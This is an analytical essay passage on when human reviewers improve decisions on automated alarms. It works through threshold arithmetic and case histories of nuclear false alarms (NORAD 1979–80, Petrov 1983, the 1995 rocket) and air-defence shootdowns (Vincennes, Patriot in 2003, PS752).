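Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, and suppose that without a reviewer the crew would act on every alarm. Each false alarm that the reviewer rejects saves the cost of acting wrongly. Each true alarm that the reviewer rejects incurs the cost of not acting. Multiplying each by how often it happens gives the condition for vetoes to help on balance:

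(1 − q) × share of false alarms rejected × cost of acting wrongly > q × share of true alarms rejected × cost of not acting

"Cost" covers everything at stake, including deaths, and only the ratio between the two costs matters. The independent check rejects 95% of false alarms and 5% of true ones. On the calm watch, where q is about 1%, its vetoes help unless missing a true alarm is more than about 1,900 times as costly as acting on a false one. In the crisis, where q is 91%, that limit falls to 1.9. A reviewer who is very valuable on the calm watch may therefore be a liability in the crisis, even though their skill hasn't changed.

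*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this trade-off for computer networks, where analysts review automated alerts and are right 90% of the time. Before any review, the system detects 98.4% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 14.3%. When analysts review every alert, the rate of false alarms that lead to action drops to 0.7%, but detection drops to 88.5%. Review removes about 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones. If one event in a hundred were an attack, full review would be better under the condition above unless a missed attack were more than about 136 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is probably not the case for a minor nuisance on an office network, but it might be for an intruder in a power station.

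The balance changes again when software proposes people as targets. If 90% of its proposals are correct and a reviewer is as good as the independent check, the reviewer's vetoes help unless losing a genuine target is more than about twice as bad as killing someone wrongly identified. Few commanders could argue that it is when no weapon is already in the air, so a competent review is easy to justify even if the software is usually right.

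The comparison so far has been with a crew that acts on every alarm. Nobody would launch nuclear weapons on an alarm that is 1% likely to be real, so the check should also do better than ignoring every alarm. It does if the number of true alarms it confirms, multiplied by the harm of not acting on a real threat, exceeds the number of false alarms it confirms, multiplied by the harm of acting on a false alarm. Together, these two conditions set the range in which the check is useful. The table gives that range as the harm of not acting on a real threat divided by the harm of acting on a false alarm.

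| | Calm watch | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 5 to 1,900 | 0.005 to 1.9 |
| Operator who confirms almost everything | 92 to 1,010 | 0.09 to 1.0 |

Below the range it is better to ignore every alarm, and above it to act on every alarm, whatever the reviewer's opinion. The range for the operator is much narrower, because a weak check can only change a decision that was already close.

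The first threshold and the reviewer also affect each other. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to factories, flight decks and control rooms where an automatic alarm alerts a human monitor. Engineers can make the alarm more sensitive if a reviewer will filter the results. But that lowers q, and a reviewer who hears mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously. In the cockpit cases that Swets and colleagues describe, officials wondered whether one true alarm in twenty was enough to keep pilots responding quickly.

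### When waiting is worth the delay

The veto condition ignores the time a check takes. If the attack is real, lives or weapons may be lost during the delay. Doctors face the same choice when a diagnostic test carries its own risk. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) solved it with two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should not treat below the lower threshold, should treat at once above the higher one, and should test only between them.

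For an alarm, let the cost of delay be the extra loss from responding after the check instead of immediately, if the attack is real. True alarms that the reviewer rejects incur the full cost of not acting, as before, and true alarms that the reviewer confirms now incur the cost of delay. Waiting is better than acting at once if

(1 − q) × share of false alarms rejected × cost of acting wrongly > q × (share of true alarms rejected × cost of not acting + share of true alarms confirmed × cost of delay)

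If delay does no harm, this condition is the same as the veto condition. If the check arrives after the decision window has closed, waiting for it has the same result as not acting.

Survivable forces, such as submarines at sea, reduce both harms on the right-hand side, those of failing to launch and of launching late. Suppose the crisis alarm is 91% likely to be real and a launch by mistake counts as 100 units of harm. These figures are invented too. If all of a country's missiles are in silos, failing to launch might count as 50 and launching late as 20. The left side is then 8.6 and the right side 19.5, so launching at once is better by this formula. If most of the warheads are on submarines, the country can still retaliate after losing its silos, and the two harms might be 10 and 4. The right side falls to 3.9, and waiting is better, even though the alarm is just as likely to be real.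 If starting a nuclear war by mistake is thousands of times worse than losing the silo missiles, waiting is better in both cases. On the calm watch, even a confirmed alarm would not justify a launch with these figures.

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American launch policies, from launching on warning to launching only after impact. For each policy, they calculated the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond, and roughly estimated how many forces would survive. A president who has to choose during an alarm can assume that the submarines will survive. A government choosing a policy in advance must also count the loss of deterrence that worries Chambers and colleagues, since that loss would come from a policy of waiting rather than from a single decision to wait.

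A decision-maker may also have several chances to wait. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model compares the expected loss from giving a warning now with that from giving it at each later moment. The analyst warns now if that has the lowest expected loss, and otherwise waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that an attack will come eventually, so a warning can be too early but never false. This simplification is reasonable for the Pacific in late 1941 but would be dangerous in a missile-warning centre.

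How much a longer window helps depends on how quickly staff can explain a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that a false alarm not yet explained is equally likely to be explained in each further minute. If an explanation takes three minutes on average (an invented figure), about half of false alarms remain unexplained after two minutes, 10% after seven and 1% after fourteen. The assumption is probably too optimistic, since the alarms still unexplained after the first few minutes are likely to be the difficult ones.

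They used it to estimate the effect of keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give leaders more time to decide. In their main scenario, the median estimate of the yearly chance of a launch in response to a false alarm falls from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country moves its submarines back, and to 0.3% if both do. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7% a year before any change. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and the effect doesn't depend on improving the sensors or the people who check them.

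## Did human judgement stop the false nuclear alarms of the past?

Officers have had to judge false warnings of nuclear attack, and none led to a launch. The best known are the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the Soviet alarm of September 1983 and the Russian alarm of January 1995. In the American cases, people rejected the warning mainly because the satellites and radars that should have detected a real attack had detected nothing. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983, had less evidence and relied much more on judgement, but popular accounts probably exaggerate when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

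### Test data on the warning screens, November 1979

American missile warnings passed through NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command with its computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD combined the data from all the satellites and radars and sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), these three posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. Officers there could therefore check NORAD's results against data from some of the sensors.

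If something looked like a threat, the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. The next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers. The last was a missile attack conference, which would include the president.

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, by the National Security Archive's count. In the official explanation, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had found inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the NORAD display showed more than 200 in flight. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force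 Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD itself concluded that no attack was under way eight minutes after the first false data appeared.

Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). The launch centres for Minuteman ICBMs received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Brown assured Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces.

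According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had been testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data got into the live warning display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one. Newspapers blamed an operator for loading the wrong tape.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* partly credits low political tensions, which it says made people sceptical from the start. That is debatable, since the National Security Archive describes relations as already worsening. In any case, the sensors showed no attack, which is enough to explain why officers rejected the warning. Brown praised a design that let human judgement "override computer mistakes", but the judgement his memo describes consisted largely of comparing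 one display with another.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next false alarm came from a failing 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. Because the chip was in the equipment that sent the messages, NORAD's own screens looked normal, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

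Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, used declassified documents to reconstruct the alarm of 3 June in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The documents differ on some details, so the times are approximate.

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
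| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
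| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The first reason came from other instruments, but the other two took some understanding of what an attack should look like, which is closer to what people usually mean by judgement.

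But if everybody knew by about 2:30, it is odd that the alert lasted until 2:58. The formal "no" came 29 minutes after the first warning. In Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, the order to launch the silo missiles must come by about minute twenty. Nobody proposed a launch on 3 June, and NORAD had apparently given the useful answer by telephone at minute three. Even so, an officer's private conclusion that an alarm is false does not stop the procedure the alarm has started.

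Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer moved up to the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this account "way too generous". He argues that the officers were following their checklists, which did not cover a display they distrusted. The higher conference also automatically triggered further steps, and the Pacific Command's aircraft left after everyone had stopped believing in the attack.

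On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warning recurred. SAC started its engines again. NORAD formally rejected the warning after three and a half minutes and the conference ended after four, but SAC stayed on alert for another thirteen minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time the alarm did not reach a threat assessment conference. Until then, SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new instructions, the officer would in most circumstances first compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data.

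The story of a 3 a.m. telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably belongs to this episode. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recalled hearing it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980, when the alarm ran from 2:25 to 2:58 a.m. If Gates's second-hand account is accurate, Brzezinski waited for confirmation, but he knew much less than the officers at the consoles and was much more willing to believe the alarm.

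Officials disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had "correctly evaluated" the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. The GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators seem right that nuclear war was not close. The GAO's concern is easier to understand if one considers how Moscow might have interpreted American bombers starting their engines, which an officer in Nebraska could order without consulting anyone.

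### Petrov's night, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier.

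The computer reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported four more and raised its warning to "missile attack". Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov then told the next command post that he considered the alarm false.

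Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in such a tense year. He also thought an American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles. And he knew the system was new and had given false alarms before. These reasons correspond closely to the quantities in Bayes' theorem.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the small number of missiles as Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm. It is also the best example in these cases of a person using knowledge that the machine lacked. The software could detect what looked like a rocket's exhaust, but it could not assess why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The argument was good but not conclusive. Soviet planners worried about a strike on the country's leaders, which might not need many missiles, and the first reports of a large attack could also show only a few.

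Petrov's other reasons were weaker. Another officer could have taken the political tension as a reason to believe the alarm. Distrust of a new system is sensible, but it would have led Petrov to doubt a true warning as much as a false one.

A later commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting, and the usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off clouds. The visual check could catch this mistake because a person looking at the picture bypassed the software. But the picture came from the same satellites in the same lighting. If the light could produce a false launch on the computer, it might also have hidden a real one from the crew, so an empty picture could not rule out a launch.

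Ground radar would have been a much better check. Petrov trusted it more than the satellites, and it showed nothing unusual. But radar picks up missiles minutes later than satellites do, so the lack of a radar detection meant little at first. Petrov had to give his assessment before radar could have detected an attack.

Physics Today describes Petrov's conclusion as a hunch. Thirty years later, the journalist Don Sweeney reports, Petrov told the BBC that he was still convinced his fellow officers would have reported an attack, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". He also said he was no hero and had only done his job. If he was right about his colleagues, the episode is to his credit, but it is little evidence for the value of putting an officer in that position, since the result depended on who was on duty.

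### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Podvig doubts that Petrov's superiors would have believed the alarm if he had reported an incoming attack, or that they would have launched missiles because of it. If they would have done both, then the familiar account is true, and Petrov "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation" by not reporting an attack, as Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*

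Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors by staying silent, because the system automatically sent it up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. His assessment followed by the same route. Above him were the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone at these levels was ready to treat the alarm as a real attack, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help.

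Even if Soviet leaders had believed the 1983 alarm, their procedure did not call for launch on warning. Soviet planners had rejected that option because they expected enough of their missiles to survive a first strike, and because they had no radars far enough forward to give the leaders time to decide. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders believed an attack was coming, they could send a "preliminary command" that connected the circuits needed for a launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig argues that the worst realistic outcome in 1983 was a preliminary command.

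Earlier Soviet false alarms support him. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the computer in training mode to show a senior party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and the simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, the system processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm led the leadership to begin the launch procedure.

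Podvig's case is strong, but there are almost no official documents on these incidents, and he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A preliminary command would also have been a serious step, because it would have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The Soviet system could technically have launched on warning, so the barrier to doing so was a policy that leaders could in principle have abandoned under pressure. Still, anyone who says that Petrov prevented a war needs to explain why the leaders would have abandoned that policy over a warning of five missiles. Whether or not he did, Petrov deserves the praise he has received for giving his superiors a correct assessment when he could not know what they would do with it.

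Russia's present policy may offer less protection. Since 2020, its published nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, before anything has exploded. Podvig thinks the basic procedure may not have changed, and that the wording may be meant to keep opponents uncertain. If the procedure has changed, a mistaken report from a satellite centre would be much more dangerous than in 1983.

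### A real rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket launched from the site before. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, in view of an early-warning radar on Russia's Kola peninsula. By all indications the Russian early-warning system raised an alarm, and news of the launch reached at least one command centre in Moscow.

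In this case the radar had correctly detected a rocket, so a second radar would only have confirmed it. The missing information was the rocket's purpose. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. Norway later changed how it sends such notices.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising nuclear weapons, to confer with his commanders. Many accounts describe this as the moment when Russia came closest to launching nuclear weapons. Podvig doubts that it happened. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Podvig does not say how long the alert lasted or what ended it, so the case is poor evidence for or against anyone's judgement, though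 it does show how easily an organisation can fail to give a reviewer the one fact they need.

### Judgement or a second sensor?

Without people, a simple rule could still have stopped the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980: disregard any attack on NORAD's display that no sensor has detected. SAC's new instructions after June 1980 were close to such a rule. Calling these alarms victories for human judgement over machines would therefore overstate what the officers did. They used one part of the warning system to correct another, and in June 1980 they had the bombers' engines started before they had finished checking.

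The officers did contribute something that a rule might not have. Nobody had planned for simulated missiles on a live display or stray twos in a test message. The officers saw a screen full of missiles while the sensors detected nothing, and they correctly judged which to trust without having seen the fault before. Now that both failures are known, a programmer can easily write a rule for them.

A less famous alarm on 3 October 1979 gives better evidence of judgement, because a sensor was wrong. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and misidentified it as a submarine-launched missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom reported that one of the three radars on the West Coast had indicated the launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles out to sea. A war would be unlikely to start with a single missile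 aimed at open water. Procedure still called for the duty officer to bring Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general into an emergency call. The duty staff considered making the call and decided against it.

The closest thing to a success rate comes from a Soviet mishap in the mid-1970s, also described by Podvig. A technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Officers at all but one recognised it as a mistake, and the remaining centre put its unit on alert. That so many officers refused to follow a plausible order is encouraging. But about one failure in thirty is not a small rate for nuclear weapons, and the mishap did no harm mainly because going on alert did not launch any missiles.

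The human contribution also depended on access to data other than the machine's conclusion. Petrov's crew had the satellite picture, and SAC had direct data from some of the sensors. Podvig asks what would have happened in June 1980 if the display had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a few random numbers. He suggests that calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the software had reached its assessment either.

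### The alarms that historians cannot study

All of these alarms ended without a war, but a selection effect limits what that shows. If a false alarm had led to a large nuclear exchange, there would probably have been no Senate inquiry, no declassified timeline and few historians left to study it. A list of survived alarms would therefore look much the same whether the safeguards were excellent or merely lucky.

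The absence of war after these false alarms is only weak evidence that the risk was low. The four cases included five alarms, counting 3 and 6 June separately. If each alarm had a 1% chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through all five would be 95%. If each had a 20% chance, it would still be 33%. Surviving all five is therefore only about three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Even this comparison treats survival as ordinary evidence, although a war might have left nobody to record it.

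The number of alarms that stopped at each stage is better evidence, because the record would also show any alarm that went a step too far without causing a war. By Hart and Goldwater's count, American officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four incidents reached a threat assessment conference, and none ever reached a missile attack conference. So the warning staff were good at stopping false alarms early, at least in the conditions of those eighteen months.

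Those conditions may have been lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have had worse results during a serious political crisis or Soviet missile tests. In March 1980, between the two NORAD failures, Soviet submarine crews launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. That launch alone led to a threat assessment conference. If the faulty chip had produced its false alarm at the same time, the sensors would have been detecting real missiles.

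Every past warning was false, so there is also no evidence of how often sceptical officers would reject a real one. An officer who rejected every warning without looking at it would have a perfect record. Petrov's reasons for doubt would have been just as persuasive if the United States really had launched five missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised a related concern when they asked whether the crews who handled the stray data so well in June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data, perhaps planted by the attacker. They did not answer the question, and no later alarm has provided evidence to settle it.

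## What did air-defence crews do with seconds or minutes?

Air-defence crews have sometimes fired on false alarms and killed people. Their record is more informative than the nuclear one in one respect, because investigators could compare what a crew believed with what its sensors had recorded.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military jets. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, computers, displays and missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's data tapes with the crew's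 testimony. The distances and altitudes below match the tapes, and the times are Greenwich time.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | – | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 fighter |
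| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 14 | 12,000 | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending, and Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |

Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type, so it did not identify this one as civilian, though later writers disagree about that. Its data correctly showed that the aircraft climbed steadily until the missile hit it, and that its transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with a code, sent only the code 6760 in Mode III. Airliners use Mode III, and only military aircraft use Mode II. Because military aircraft can also use Mode III, the code suggested an airliner but did not prove it.

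The F-14 identification came from a mistake with a separate transponder display. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off, then left the equipment set to receive signals from the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied, since radio signals were travelling unusually far in that morning's weather. The display showed Mode II code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner. When the tactical information coordinator challenged the airliner again, he got only a Mode III reply, but by then the crew had started calling it an F-14.

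The officer coordinating air defence also had a sailor check the airline schedule. Flight 655 was listed, but the sailor reported that no flight was due. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistake partly to the dark room, the time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

In the last minute, whenever the ship's internal circuit was free, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own display showed it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the coordinator read out the distance, which was falling, and others mistook it for the altitude. Three colleagues also remembered a descent,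 but his reports may have influenced their memories. Another crew member remembered 7,800 feet, which was the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not display altitude. He relied on a senior air-defence adviser, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout on his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser said. Rogers had moved the adviser from his usual post to sit beside him, and the less experienced replacement failed to provide the double check expected of that post.

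Officials disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely. An unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship in the middle of a battle and was not answering warnings, so in his view Rogers had to treat it as hostile even without the F-14 label. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. The evidence seems to favour Crist and Fogarty. Rogers had already rejected his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar, so he was still open to doubt.

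The unanswered warnings were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because an airliner was quite likely to stay silent, as a hostile fighter would. Vincennes sent some of the warnings on a military frequency. Those on the civil distress frequency addressed an "unknown aircraft" by its course and speed, so a pilot could easily miss that they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that frequency anyway, since he was climbing and had to talk to two control centres.

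The crew's expectations came partly from real events. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the American frigate Stark, which did not fire back. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Of the 150 challenges that American ships had issued in the previous month, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But crews mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures are a poor guide to how likely an unknown aircraft leaving a shared airport was to be military. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Omani air traffic control in the week ending 13 July.

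Eighteen miles away, the frigate Sides tracked the same aircraft. Some of the crew took it for a "Haj" flight, their name for this regular service, and the captain judged that it was no threat. He considered how far it would pass from his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals from it and what earlier flights had done. He was in an easier position than Rogers because the aircraft was not heading for Sides. The published timeline contains no message passing his judgement to Vincennes. The headquarters in Bahrain agreed that Vincennes could fire if it warned the aircraft first. But the headquarters had no usable live data and knew only what Vincennes had reported, so its agreement added almost no evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

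### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used Patriot batteries mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Their software twice classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, and three airmen died.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before midnight, Greenwich time, on 22 March. The Americans wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004). The battery received no reply from the aircraft's identification equipment. It could not easily ask anyone else, because its communications suite was still on the way from the United States. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*,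 the battery reached battalion headquarters by radio through another battery, which had the voice and data links it lacked.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the self-defence rules and fired, killing both men on board. The British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early, and their exercises had not taught them to recognise false alarms. If the missile had been real, it would have been heading for the crew's own radar, and waiting would have been dangerous.

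In another incident, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired, hitting the radar but killing nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system. That left nobody at the battery to notice the mistake, and the pilot had little time to find out whose radar it was.

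On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Less is publicly known about this decision. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published only a summary of its classified report on Patriot. The board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

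The Board identified three general weaknesses. Mode IV, the coded military system for recognising friendly aircraft, "performed very poorly". It had done so in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. Data links between air-defence systems were far worse than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third weakness was how the Army operated Patriot. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software.

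That protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in thirty days, more than 4,000 for each of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of these eleven engagements was a mistake. Measured against all sorties, the error rate was about one in 20,000, which would be impressive in many other settings.

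The engineering psychologist John Hawley studied Patriot for the Army over several decades. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, he argues, like Fitts and his colleagues, that people are poor at monitoring automatic systems. He adds that crews need much deeper training than the Army gave them if they are to step in when such a system fails. According to MIT Technology Review, the display showed operators the computers' conclusions as icons, so a crew that wanted to question a missile symbol had to look for the evidence behind it.

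It would be unfair to judge the protocol only by its mistakes, since the Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or death. *Machine Failing (2024)* puts more of the blame for both the Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes disaster on earlier flaws in how the military buys and develops software. That explanation fits Patriot better, because Aegis had recorded the airliner's climb correctly. Even so, designers had left altitude off the large screens on Vincennes and built a transponder display that could keep picking up signals from the wrong place.

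### Flight PS752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, then put its air defences on high alert for a counterattack. About four hours later, a Revolutionary Guard missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The unit operated a Tor, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

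Iran says the crew set up the vehicle with its heading 105 degrees off, hours before its radar detected the airliner. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* found this consistent with the evidence. Tehran's main airport lay southeast of the unit, at a compass bearing of about 135 degrees. Adding the 105-degree error gives 240, roughly southwest, so an airliner leaving the airport seemed to be arriving from Iraq.

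General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's own timeline gives him longer:

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator classifies it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to the coordination centre, which receives nothing |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
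| 06:15:09 | He fires the second |

The operator had 43 seconds between classifying the target and firing, including 20 seconds after his message reportedly failed. Iran says its rules required him to get approval before firing. That requirement brought a second person into the decision, but it worked only if the operator held fire when he got no reply. The Canadian team could not confirm that he ever sent the message. If communications did fail, the team thought an overloaded network or overworked staff was a more plausible cause than jamming, for which it found no evidence.

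The centre might well have known the answer. Iran required each airliner to get military clearance before starting its engines, and the military had cleared Flight 752 about 20 minutes before the launch. Iran has not explained whether anyone passed the list of cleared flights to the missile units. The airliner was also climbing on a normal path, whereas a cruise missile usually flies low. The operator could have noticed the climb without contacting anyone, but Hajizadeh said that the air-defence network had warned its units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night. The United States launched none, and these false warnings made the next false alarm easier to believe.

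The best chance to catch the alignment error came before Flight 752 took off. The Canadian team thinks the unit was probably operational for about six hours. Nine other airliners left the airport that morning, four of them after Iran says the crew moved the vehicle and misaligned it. Those four would probably have appeared to come from the wrong direction. An officer who compared one of their tracks with the airport's departures could have found the fault without time pressure. The team concluded that the unit's superiors very likely missed several such opportunities.

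### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Patriot and Aegis can both fire with very little human involvement, but the two American services have used them differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses this comparison to argue that the habit of trusting a machine comes partly from the organisation, whose doctrine, training and certification can all create it even when the technology is the same.

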